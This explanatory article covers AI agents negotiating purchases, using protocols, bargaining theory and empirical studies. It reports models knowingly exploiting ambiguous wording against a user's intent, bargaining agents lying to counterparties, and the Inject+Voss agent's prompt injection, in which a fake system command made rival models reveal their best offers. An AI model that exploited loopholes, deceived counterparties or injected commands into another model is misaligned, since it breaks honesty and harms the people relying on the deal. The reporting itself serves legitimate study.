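These results concern cost, and a document with a bad definition would save just as much money. If the glove document uses the word "case" without defining how many boxes it holds, each company's model may write a program that assumes a different number. The hash would show that both sides have the same text, but not that they interpret it the same way.

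In the survey by Yuan and colleagues, Agora is nevertheless one of only two protocols out of 18 to get full marks for clarification, shared context and verification. If a definition stops working, for instance because the manufacturer changes its pack size, the agents can reopen the discussion and agree on a new document.

The Agent Network Protocol has adopted a similar idea. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) describes how one agent proposes a protocol in natural language, the other accepts or amends it, and both generate code. They then agree on test data and try the code together. If the test required both programs to convert one case of gloves into boxes, one would return 10 and the other 8, which could expose the problem. According to the white paper, such negotiation is slow and would be very costly if agents repeated it for every exchange. How to reward agents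 for sharing the protocols they have worked out remains an open question in the paper.

Agora remains mainly a research project. In August 2025 Bădică and colleagues judged that proposals like it were at a very early stage and might not find wide acceptance. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) still included it among four emerging protocols worth analysing, alongside MCP, A2A and the Agent Network Protocol. There is little sign so far of companies using Agora to trade.

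### When one side profits from ambiguity

The weather agent had no reason to mislead the tour agent about the temperature, but the manufacturer gains from the misunderstanding over cases, so its agent may not clear it up. If the group's agent asks, the manufacturer's agent can avoid the question by replying that the gloves come in "our standard case".

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave economists a reason to expect such vagueness in 1982. They showed that an informed party whose interests differ from the listener's can credibly convey only coarse information when its messages don't directly affect either side's payoff. The further their interests diverge, the coarser the information tends to be.

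A self-interested agent can also insist on a precise definition when that definition benefits it. Suppose the group's hello message lists two glove contexts, one that counts delivery in calendar days and one that counts working days. The manufacturer's agent chooses between them, so it can pick working days. "10 days" then means two weeks. Under the group's mandate, each day of delay counts as 20 cents per case, so the choice costs the group 800 euros on the order. In Agora, an agent that gets such a definition into a protocol document benefits on every later order until somebody reopens the discussion.

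The group has some simple defences. Its agent can list only contexts that its staff have read, and it can ask for the price per box and the total number of boxes, so that the deal does not depend on what "standard case" means. Certifying terms by their use is a weaker defence here, because the manufacturer's agent could label the twenty products as the group expects and apply a different definition later.

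Experiments confirm that models can knowingly exploit an ambiguity. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible but to comply with a user's requests. When the user asked for "some" of the objects, Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately, it correctly said every time that the user wanted more than one. It gave one whether the object was cheap or expensive, and even when it had 10,000 to give.

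Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to hand over one object, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more. But when the task was to apply a card-game rule that mixed "and" with "or", Claude exploited the ambiguity more than any other commercial model. In one example it worked out both readings and claimed the 90 points that the more favourable one allowed, although it fell far short of choosing the more favourable reading every time. A group of models trained to reason at length mostly did not exploit the loopholes, so greater reasoning ability does not necessarily make this behaviour more common.

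These models are from 2024 and early 2025. Each responded to a single request, so nobody could object, ask what "some" meant or choose to deal with someone else. The researchers had also given the models a goal that conflicted with the user's. A seller's mandate creates a similar conflict, but the results do not show how often a seller's agent would act on it during a negotiation.

Evidence from actual bargaining is more about honesty than definitions. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents that knew more than their counterparties were systematically dishonest, and the counterparties were somewhat too ready to believe them. In one exchange, a seller that could have gone down to 1.29 dollars called 1.95 dollars a "fair price". The agents' dishonesty did not get them better deals. Lying about a price is different from leaving a term vague, but the dishonesty still undermines the assumption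 that a counterparty will answer every query truthfully.

No published experiment appears to have tested the situation that matters most for the glove order, where two agents bargain over an ambiguous contract term and one side gains if it stays ambiguous. Researchers could test this with a seller's agent that earns more when "case" remains undefined, then measure how often the buyer's agent gets a clear answer and how often it pays for boxes that never arrive.

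## The rules of bargaining and how well agents follow them

Two agents that mean the same thing by "case" still have to agree on a price. A2A doesn't set the order in which they bargain, so an agent can send three offers in a row, withdraw one or stop replying. A bargaining protocol sets stricter rules, and economists have worked out what price rational bargainers would reach under some of these rules. Their results can be checked on the simplest glove purchase, where only the price is open. The manufacturer will accept no less than 30 euros a case, and the hospital group will pay no more than 50.

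### Taking turns

Under the alternating-offers protocol, the two sides take turns proposing a price until one accepts the other's offer. Delay has to reduce the value of a deal, because otherwise each side could hold out for ever. Economists express this loss as a discount factor, the fraction of a gain's value that remains after one round of waiting. Suppose the group's factor is 0.9 and the manufacturer's is 0.8 because it needs cash sooner. A gain of 10 euros a case that comes a round later is then worth 9 euros to the group and 8 euros to the manufacturer.

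Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, proved that only one division of the surplus is stable if both sides are rational, know each other's limits and discount factors, and ignore threats that the other side would not carry out. Let *x* be the share the group keeps when it makes the offer, and *y* the share the manufacturer keeps when it makes the offer. The group should leave the manufacturer just enough to make refusal pointless. By refusing, the manufacturer would get *y* one round later, which is worth 0.8*y* now, so 1 − *x* = 0.8*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = 0.9*x*. Solving the two equations gives *x* = 0.2/0.28, or 71.4 per cent. In general, if *d*₁ is the discount factor of the side that opens and *d*₂ that of the other side:

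share of the side that opens = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

If the group makes the first offer, it keeps 14.29 of the 20 euros and pays 35.71, compared with a price of 37.14 if the manufacturer opens. A threat by the manufacturer to refuse anything below 40 euros is not credible, because refusing 35.71 would bring it only 37.14 a round later. With a discount factor of 0.8, that later gain of 7.14 euros is worth 5.71 now, the same as its gain from accepting.

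Making the first offer improves a side's price by 1.43 euros a case here, but patience has a larger effect. If the manufacturer could wait as easily as the group, with a factor of 0.9, the price would be 39.47 euros even with the group opening. Between software agents, going first hardly matters. A loss of 10 or 20 per cent a round makes sense when a round takes weeks, but two agents can exchange offers in seconds. If rounds get shorter while the loss from a week's delay stays the same, the price converges on 36.41 euros whichever side opens. The group keeps its advantage because it can wait more easily, so having plenty of stock may improve its price more than a clever opening offer would.

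The price also depends on whether each round of bargaining costs a fraction of the gain or a fixed sum, a version Rubinstein also solved. If a round costs the group 1 euro a case and the manufacturer 2, a group that makes the first offer takes the whole surplus and pays 30 euros. If the costs are reversed, it keeps only 1 euro of the surplus and pays 49. Reversing this small difference in costs moves the price by 19 euros, which is a reason not to take the exact prices too seriously.

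Evidence from real trade supports the general point about patience. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices and experienced traders captured more of the surplus.

In Rubinstein's model, the first offer is always accepted, so the talks end at once. If one side has private information, rational bargainers may need a second round. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared language model agents with that benchmark in simulated supply-chain deals. The agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the benchmark. They captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus before discounting for delay but only 66.2 per cent after it, compared with 96.4 per cent for rational bargainers. The size of the loss from delay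 depends on the discount factors the researchers chose, but the agents plainly took longer than they needed to.

### Deadlines and the last offer

A deadline gives power to whoever makes the last offer, since the other side can only take it or get nothing. Game theorists find the price by backward induction, starting from the final round. Suppose the protocol allows two offers and the group makes the first. In the second round, the manufacturer could claim all 20 euros. Those 20 euros are worth as much to it as 16 euros in the first round, so the group has to open with an offer of 46 euros.

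| Offers allowed | Who would make the last offer | Price if the group opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group | 30.00 euros |
| 2 | Manufacturer | 46.00 euros |
| 3 | Group | 31.60 euros |
| 4 | Manufacturer | 43.12 euros |
| No limit | – | 35.71 euros |

A group that accepts a limit of four offers without counting the turns ends up more than 7 euros a case worse off than it would with no limit.

*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent that makes these calculations. It uses Rubinstein's formula when there is no deadline and backward induction when there is one. The result of backward induction jumps back and forth with the number of rounds when delay reduces the payoffs only slightly, so the agent blends the two methods and relies fully on backward induction only near the end.

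Principals can also change what happens at the deadline. In final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for salaries, an arbitrator must choose one of the two sides' offers. Yildiz, in *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, studied an arbitrator who picks the offer with the larger product of the two sides' gains. In the glove purchase, that is the price closer to 40 euros. If the group opens at 36, the manufacturer can answer with 44, which is just as close to 40, and get it. When both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, the group's best opening offer is 39.47, the price they would reach without a deadline. Two companies could therefore limit their agents to a few messages without favouring either side, if they trusted the arbitrator.

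### Nash's solution

Yildiz's arbitrator applies a rule that John Nash proposed in 1950. Nash did not model offers and counteroffers. He asked what a reasonable division should look like and set four conditions:

- No other deal is better for both sides.
- Bargainers in identical positions get identical gains.
- The units in which each side measures its gains make no difference.
- Removing options that nobody would have chosen does not change the result.

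The only rule that meets all four is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. For the gloves, the product at a price of *p* euros is (50 − *p*)(*p* − 30), which peaks at 100 when the price is 40 euros. It is 96 at 38 euros and 75 at 45.

The same rule works for deals with several terms. Early payment at 38 euros gives each side a gain of 11 euros a case, so the product of the gains is 121, and an agent that compared these products would choose it over late payment at 40. Nash's price also depends on each side's alternatives. If a rival offers the group the same gloves for 44 euros, the group's limit drops to 44 and Nash's price to 37.

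Yildiz notes that Nash's and Rubinstein's solutions are close when both sides lose equally little by waiting. They still differ when one side is more patient, which is why the quick exchange between a patient group and an impatient manufacturer ended at 36.41 euros rather than 40.

People often end up near Nash's price without calculating it. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human bargainers with a range from 225,000 to 235,000 dollars reliably settled at about 230,000, even when they could exchange only numbers. Under the same restriction, buyers running on four small OpenAI models all opened at 225,000 dollars, and two of the models, acting as sellers, revealed their lowest price early. Larger systems have since done better, and *PieArena: Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* describes agents that outperform trained MBAs.

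### How fast to concede

Most negotiating agents follow a rule for making concessions rather than solving for an equilibrium, because they don't know the other side's limit or patience.

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen published one of the oldest bargaining rules in 1930. Under his rule, the side that would lose the smaller share of its gain by giving in should make the next concession. Suppose the group offers 36 euros and the manufacturer asks for 46. If the group gave in, its gain would fall from 14 euros to 4, a loss of 71 per cent. If the manufacturer gave in, its gain would fall from 16 euros to 6, a loss of 63 per cent, so the manufacturer should concede next. If both sides keep following the rule, they end up at Nash's price. However, each side has to know the other's gains, which companies prefer to hide.

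An agent can manage without that knowledge by letting the clock decide. In 1998 Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, set out a family of concession tactics, and their time-dependent formula is still in use. Let *t* be the fraction of the available time that has passed. For a group that opens at 35 euros and has a limit of 50, the formula is:

offer = 35 + 15 × *t*^(1/β)

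The number β sets the shape of the curve. *Reaching Unanimous Agreements Within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (2016) gives the usual names for the three types of agent. A Boulware agent (β below 1) concedes little until late, a linear agent (β = 1) concedes steadily, and a conceder (β above 1) makes most of its concessions at the start. Boulware agents are named after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and refusing to change it.

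| Time used | Boulware, β = 0.2 | Linear, β = 1 | Conceder, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.00 euros | 35.00 euros | 35.00 euros |
| A quarter | 35.01 euros | 38.75 euros | 46.37 euros |
| Half | 35.47 euros | 42.50 euros | 48.06 euros |
| Three-quarters | 38.56 euros | 46.25 euros | 49.16 euros |
| All | 50.00 euros | 50.00 euros | 50.00 euros |

Negotiation software from TU Delft, a Dutch university, adds a special case called the hardliner, an agent with β = 0 that never moves from its opening offer.

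If the manufacturer's agent came down from 50 euros to 30 at a steady rate, it would agree on about 36.85 euros with the Boulware agent, 41.43 with the linear agent and 45.92 with the conceder. Holding out gets a better price against a steady opponent, but the manufacturer can reason the same way. Two linear agents agree on 41.43 euros after 43 per cent of the available time. Two Boulware agents agree on the same price after 84 per cent, so both wait about twice as long for no better price, and a lost message near the deadline could leave them without a deal.

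Faratin and colleagues left the choice of β to whoever builds the agent. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) addresses both that choice and a problem that arises when market prices move during the talks. For example, the group's linear agent might have reached 42.50 euros at the halfway point when a rival quotes 46. If the agent lowers its limit from 50 to 46 and recalculates, its next offer, at 60 per cent of the time, will be 41.60. The manufacturer would see the group take back a concession, which many bargaining protocols forbid. The freight system adjusts its curve so that a new limit never makes it take back a concession.

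Researchers have compared such strategies since 2010 in the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). ANAC (2025) had a league for bargaining against other agents, a league in which an agent buys and sells for a factory in a simulated supply chain, and a pilot with human opponents. Entrants often try to identify the opponent's curve and adapt to it. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an agent that waits until a Boulware opponent is probably within 15 per cent of its minimum, which for a curve like the one above happens in the last 3 per cent of the available time. The agent then cuts the lowest score it would accept from 0.5 to 0.3 and may propose the best offer it has received so far.

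ChargingBoul makes no late concession to a hardliner, because a failed negotiation hurts the hardliner more over a whole tournament. This tactic is sound when the aim is to finish above rivals, but a hospital group that needs gloves doesn't care how the manufacturer ranks. If the group gave in at 45 euros a case, it would still gain 5 euros on each one.

Tournaments now include language models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) put nine of them into a small market with rule-based and trained agents. The organisers gave each model its exact limits and the full history of offers, but used ordinary software to stop all agents, including the models, from making illegal offers or withdrawing concessions.

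### Auctions that reward the truth

If several manufacturers can supply the gloves, the group can hold an auction instead of haggling. In an ordinary sealed tender, the lowest bidder wins and is paid the price it bid. A manufacturer willing to accept as little as 30 euros should therefore bid more than that, and how much more depends on what it expects its rivals to bid.

William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidders don't need to guess what their rivals will bid if the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. Suppose three manufacturers have minimum prices of 30, 36 and 41 euros a case and bid exactly those amounts. The first wins and receives 36 euros a case.

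The agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it is paid. If it bid 34 euros a case instead of its true cost of 30, it would still be paid 36. If it bid 38, it would lose an order on which it could have made 6 euros a case. Bidding below cost can also lose it money. If it bid 27 and a rival bid 28, it would have to supply the gloves for 28, at a loss of 2 euros a case. The agent can't do better than bid its true cost, whatever the others bid. Economists call a mechanism with this property strategy-proof. When the auctioneer is selling rather than buying, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

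The property holds only if the rivals bid independently and the auctioneer follows the rules. A dishonest group could invent a bid of 31 euros and save 5 euros a case. Truthful bids also show the group each manufacturer's real limit, which it would remember when the contract came up for renewal.

### Checking offers before delivery

A language model can read the rules of an auction or of alternating offers and still break them. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) propose having software check each message before the other side receives it. They wrote bargaining rules as formats for A2A messages and hope to offer them as an extension to the protocol.

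In their format for alternating offers, an offer must carry a turn number, the proposed terms and a fixed deadline. An acceptance must identify the offer it accepts, so "42 euros sounds workable" does not count. An agent may not make its own position worse twice in a row without giving a reason. A program between the agents sends back any message that breaks a firm rule, using A2A's "input required" state. If a message is valid but looks like a mistake, the program adds a note and passes it on. In auctions, each bidder first sends a code computed from its bid, like the hashes in Agora, so that it cannot change the bid after learning the others'.

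Albayaydh and Zhao tested the idea on a task in which an even split looks fair but is wasteful. Two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent values a unit of the first good at 2 points and a unit of the second at 1, and the other agent's values are reversed. If each takes the good it prefers, they gain 400 points together. If they split both goods evenly, they gain 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum. The agents negotiated 30 times in free conversation, 30 times in the fixed format without checks, and 30 times in the fixed format with checks.

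| Model and condition | Agreements in 30 trials | Share of the maximum reached in deals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free conversation | 27 counted, about 29 after an audit | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed format | 30 | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, format and checks | 30 | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout, free conversation | 28 | 76.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed format | 30 | 83.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, format and checks | 30 | 82.8% |

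Agreements rose from about 97 per cent to 100 for one model and from 93.3 per cent to 100 for the other. That is a difference of one trial for the first and two for the second, which could easily be chance. Even 30 agreements in 30 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. Errors in counting agreements were also larger than these rises. An early version of the scoring program found agreement in only 70 per cent of Llama 3.1's free conversations, and a corrected version found 90. The researchers read the three remaining failures and found that the program had missed agreements in two of them, in one case because the agent had put the word "ACCEPT" on the wrong line.

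The researchers believe their most robust finding is that the checks made results more consistent. The spread of scores fell by almost half for Llama 3.1, but the drop for Llama 4 Scout was small enough to be due to chance. The clearest improvement, which they stress less, is that Llama 4 Scout moved well beyond the even split and found more of the gains from trade when it used the fixed format, with or without the checks. The format hardly improved Llama 3.1's results.

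In the auction, three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. The agent that valued the item most won it in all 30 trials with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1 did so once, or in 3.3 per cent of trials, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that strategy-proof rules do not guarantee truthful agents. This is correct, but the percentages make the difference between the models look larger than it was. Llama 3.1's average bid was less than 1 point below the true value, and its errors did not affect the result because any bid above 65 won at the same price. Against a rival who bid 85, however, a bid of 75 would have lost a profitable purchase.

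In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in one of 24 attempts. All the agents received the same strict format, so the task could not show whether the format helped. The researchers ran out of model access before they could try again.

This small test supports the conclusion that bargaining rules fit into A2A messages and that a program can enforce them, but it doesn't show that the checks lead to better deals. Both models are small and well behind those of late 2026, each negotiated only against copies of itself, and nobody measured how much time the checks added. The checks also miss some errors. The program would pass an order with the wrong number of boxes in a case, and it would let the group offer 51 euros unless somebody gave the program the group's limit.

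### The MIT competition

A far larger experiment tested which instructions worked best when agents bargained in ordinary language. In the AI Negotiation Competition, organised from the MIT Sloan School of Management, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) analysed the resulting 180,098 negotiations in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the differences in performance came mainly from the prompts.

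In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract, and each agent met every other agent in both roles. The contracts covered several issues, so the agents could create value by conceding on one issue in return for gains on another. Between 63 and 75 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal, depending on the exercise.

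Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness about one's own needs). A prompt could score high on both. The next table shows how an agent's own result changed, on average, when either score was 50 points higher.

| Exercise (average result) | Warmth, all talks | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all talks | Dominance, deals only |
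|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table (37 dollars) | +6 dollars | −6 dollars | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chair (28 dollars) | +3 dollars | No clear effect | +3 dollars | +4 dollars |
| Employment (1,634 points) | +112 points | −33 points | No clear effect | +28 points |
| Rental (1,900 points) | +226 points | −90 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though their terms were usually a little worse. Reaching a deal mattered a lot because an agent without one got nothing in the price exercises and only 500 points in the contract ones. Warm agents and their counterparts also earned more together across all contract talks, but not among completed deals alone.

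Dominant agents claimed more of the surplus in the chair exercise and slightly more points in completed employment deals. Vaccaro and colleagues' main results show no significant link between dominance and the rate of agreement in any of the four exercises. They also say that dominance made failure more likely, but the evidence for this is indirect: dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal.

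All these effects are averages, and individual results varied widely. Warmth and dominance together explain about 1 per cent or less of the variation in what agents earned in single negotiations. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, and people who thought to ask for empathy may also have written better prompts in other ways. Every counterpart ran on the same model, which may respond to courtesy more than other models do.

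Most participants seem to have expected the opposite. According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, many assumed a ruthless agent would do best. Even after seeing their preliminary-round results, those who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the individual agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics, and it claimed little value because so many counterparts walked away. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value". It reached deals, did well in them and left a good impression.

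Other tactics would make no sense between people. The overall winner, NegoMate, wrote an analysis before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, covering its role, the importance of each issue and the point at which to walk away. Textbooks have long recommended such preparation, but no human negotiator would repeat it that often. The prompt that earned the most points in the contract exercises combined this kind of reasoning with instructions to hide it from the counterparty, because a language model may otherwise include its private analysis in its messages.

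An agent called Inject+Voss used prompt injection, placing instructions for the other side's model inside an ordinary message. It sent what looked like a system command asking the counterpart to list three offers, from its opening to its best and final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. Many counterparts complied. When one later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation coach Chris Voss. The agent was among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left, which lowered its overall ranking. A bad impression would also hurt a hospital group that buys gloves from the same manufacturer every year, but the competition included no repeat business, so it could not measure that effect.

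## What each side reveals

The agents that obeyed Inject+Voss's fake command revealed their best and final offer and lost most of their bargaining power. Yet an agent needs to know its limit to judge an offer. The hospital group's agent can't tell whether to accept 46 euros a case or walk away unless it knows that the group would pay up to 50. If the manufacturer's agent learns that limit, it can ask for 49.50 euros, refuse to move and keep 19.50 of the 20 euros of surplus.

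An agent that says too little can also miss a better deal. The two companies can trade early payment for a lower price only if one of the agents mentions that the payment date matters to its company. An agent therefore has to discuss its company's priorities without revealing its limit.

### Why some profitable trades fail

Suppose each side knows only that the other's limit lies between 20 and 60 euros, with every figure equally likely. Each submits one sealed price. If the group's bid is at least as high as the manufacturer's ask, they trade at the midpoint between the two prices.

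If both sides stated their true limits, every profitable trade would go through, but neither has a reason to do so. The group pays less if it bids below its limit and the deal still goes through. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out how far from its limit each side should set its price. In their equilibrium, a group with a limit of *v* euros bids 10 + 2*v*/3, and a manufacturer with a limit of *c* euros asks for 16.67 + 2*c*/3.

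| Manufacturer's limit | Group's limit | Ask | Bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 euros | 50 euros | 36.67 euros | 43.33 euros | Deal at 40 euros |
| 38 euros | 45 euros | 42 euros | 40 euros | No deal, and a surplus of 7 euros lost |

The two sides trade only if their limits are at least 10 euros apart. About 44 per cent of profitable trades fail, but these are the least valuable and account for only 16 per cent of the expected surplus.

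Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other rules would produce a larger expected surplus in this example, and that no rules could save every profitable trade. Their theorem applies to one buyer and one seller of a single item under these conditions:

- Each side knows its own limit and regards the other's as an independent random draw.
- The two ranges of possible limits overlap, and any value within them can occur.
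- Both sides care only about their expected gain in money, and either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money.

The result holds for any number of rounds and any kind of message, so a cleverer agent cannot talk its way around it.

But getting both sides to state their limits honestly is expensive. As in Vickrey's auction, a side has no reason to misstate its limit if the statement doesn't affect the price it gets. In the glove purchase, this would mean that the group pays the manufacturer's limit of 30 euros and the manufacturer receives the group's limit of 50, so somebody else would have to supply the missing 20. Averaged over all possible limits, the subsidy is 6.67 euros a case, as much as the entire expected surplus, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

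The conditions matter, because if both sides knew that the manufacturer's limit was below 40 euros and the group's was above it, they could trade at 40 every time. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is also possible if the two sides are sufficiently averse to risk. Risk aversion probably matters more for a family selling its house than for a hospital group buying gloves.

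### Whether agents exploit what they know

Theory predicts that a side that knows both limits will take most of the surplus. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, all five models did the opposite. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained and only the seller knew both limits, the uninformed buyer got 70 per cent of the surplus. Uninformed agents opened with an offer beyond the other side's limit in about two-thirds of trials, while informed agents opened more softly and conceded more. (Nearly all of these talks ended in a deal, which does not contradict the theorem, because the researchers chose ranges that never overlapped.)

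A hospital group should not count on such restraint. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit from bargaining, and it became a stronger but less honest negotiator. A manufacturer could train its agent the same way.

### Ten models and three levels of disclosure

In November 2026, researchers at Stanford University and the University of Maryland published *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of what happens when agents know more about each other. They put ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI into three small markets. In the main tests, copies of one model played every role.

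| Market | Set-up | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Two agents swap units of two goods, without money, in up to eight messages | Which good the other side values more | The exact value of each good to the other side |
| Bargaining | A buyer and a seller haggle over one item in two, four or six messages | Whether any price would suit both | The other side's limit |
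| Auction | Three buyers and three sellers each submit one sealed price | The order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs | Everyone's exact value or cost |

At a third level, called "least", agents knew only their own values.

The main measure is realised performance. In trade and auctions, this is the total gain as a share of the maximum. In bargaining, every deal over a given item creates the same surplus, so the researchers scored how evenly the price *p* divides it between a buyer with limit *v* and a seller with limit *c*:

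score = 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)²

This is the product from Nash's solution divided by its largest possible value, so an even split scores 1. Failed talks score 0. For the gloves, a price of 45 euros scores 4 × 5 × 15/400 = 0.75, and a price of 49 euros scores 4 × 1 × 19/400 = 0.19. A price of 31 euros also scores 0.19, although the hospital group would much prefer it to 49. The score is therefore more useful for designing a fair marketplace than for choosing an agent to buy gloves.

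A second measure, candidate quality, scores the best offer anyone made, provided it left neither side worse off than no deal. In auctions, it scores the trades that would have been matched by ranking the submitted prices. The gap between candidate quality and realised performance shows how much value the agents found but failed to secure. If the group's agent proposed 40 euros and the two sides settled at 49, candidate quality would be 1, realised performance 0.19 and the gap 0.81.

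More information helped some models and harmed others:

| Market | Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Bargaining, six messages | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining, six messages | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |

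The auction results are the most consistent, with nine of the ten models doing worse under full disclosure. Candidate quality stayed above 99 per cent, so the auction was still pairing the right buyers and sellers, but bids fell short of asking prices. Sellers on every model added larger markups to their costs, and buyers on all but one model bid further below their values. In the glove purchase, a group that knows the manufacturer would accept 30 euros a case might bid 35, while a manufacturer that knows the group would pay 50 might ask for 45. They would lose a surplus of 20 euros a case because each tried to take most of it. Haggling agents could have corrected the mistake, but the agents in the auction had only one attempt.

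In the trade market, Erdogan and colleagues counted extractive counteroffers, which raise the proposer's gain but reduce both the other side's gain and the total, compared with the previous offer. Suppose the manufacturer offers gloves at 38 euros with payment after 30 days, which gives each side a gain of 11 euros a case. The group's agent replies with 36 euros and payment after 90 days. The group would gain 14 euros and the manufacturer 6, so the total would fall from 22 to 20.

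In markets that gave the second agent more room for extractive counteroffers, full disclosure raised the number GPT-6 Sol made from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5. GPT-6 Luna also made more such offers under full disclosure, but total gains still rose, so these offers don't always make a deal worse overall. They may also do less harm when money changes hands. Agents in these markets could claim more only by changing the quantities they swapped, whereas a glove buyer who wants a larger share can ask for a lower price and leave the early payment in place.

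Disclosing exact values helped more when there were more goods to negotiate over. With ten goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better under full disclosure than under coarse disclosure, and the tenth did about equally well under both. A supply contract with a dozen terms may be more like the ten-good case than a dispute over one price.

In bargaining, whether the seller benefited from knowing both sides' limits also depended on who made the offer. When the seller made the only offer, it gained more from being the only one to know both limits than it did under coarse disclosure, for all ten models. When the buyer made the only offer, the same knowledge did not help the seller for nine of the ten. This may partly explain the restraint in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where both sides made offers in every round and neither could present the other with a final price.

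These results come from one run per market with the models set to low reasoning effort, so small differences may not hold up in repeat runs. The researchers also supplied the information, and it was always true. A hospital group would have to decide whether to believe the manufacturer's figures.

### Bargaining over quantity as well as price

Private information can also distort what the two sides trade. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether customers will want about 80 units or about 40. The seller considers both equally likely. A contract sets a quantity and a total payment. The quantity determines the size of the surplus, and the payment determines how the two sides split it.

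The best quantity is 80 units for the high-demand buyer and 40 for the low-demand one. By the study's formulas, these contracts would create surpluses of about 2,161 and 961 dollars respectively. A compromise of 60 units would waste about 366 dollars with either buyer, or 17 per cent of the larger surplus and 38 per cent of the smaller. The high-demand buyer may still want to pose as a low-demand one to pay less.

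In the theoretical benchmark, rational agents agree within two rounds. If the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. If the seller opens, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A low-demand buyer rejects it and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round.

The models took longer, partly because sellers that made the first offer usually skipped this test and proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint. Buyers that made the first offer revealed their demand, asking for 77.8 units on average when it was high and 41.6 when it was low. High-demand buyers sometimes planned to pose as low-demand ones, but they did so least when they were impatient, which is when they have the most reason to in theory.

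The models also divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts. Impatient buyers got 40 per cent, compared with a predicted share of about 13 per cent, and patient buyers got 71 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent.

Some agents signed contracts that lost money for their own side, despite instructions to refuse them. This happened in 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the weakest models and in none between the strongest. Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers, probably because a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, while a buyer has to estimate its sales. A short program that calculates the expected profit before an agent accepts would catch most of these errors.

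### Secrets that slip out

An agent may also reveal its limit by accident. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as representatives of consumers in disputes over refunds, bills and sales. Depending on the model, agents told the other side their principal's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations. One agent asked for a credit of 165 dollars, added that its client would file a complaint unless the two sides agreed on at least 145, and got 145.

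Sixteen of the 17 models revealed their price limit more often than they broke it. An agent can follow an instruction never to accept less than $145 and still tell the other side that number.

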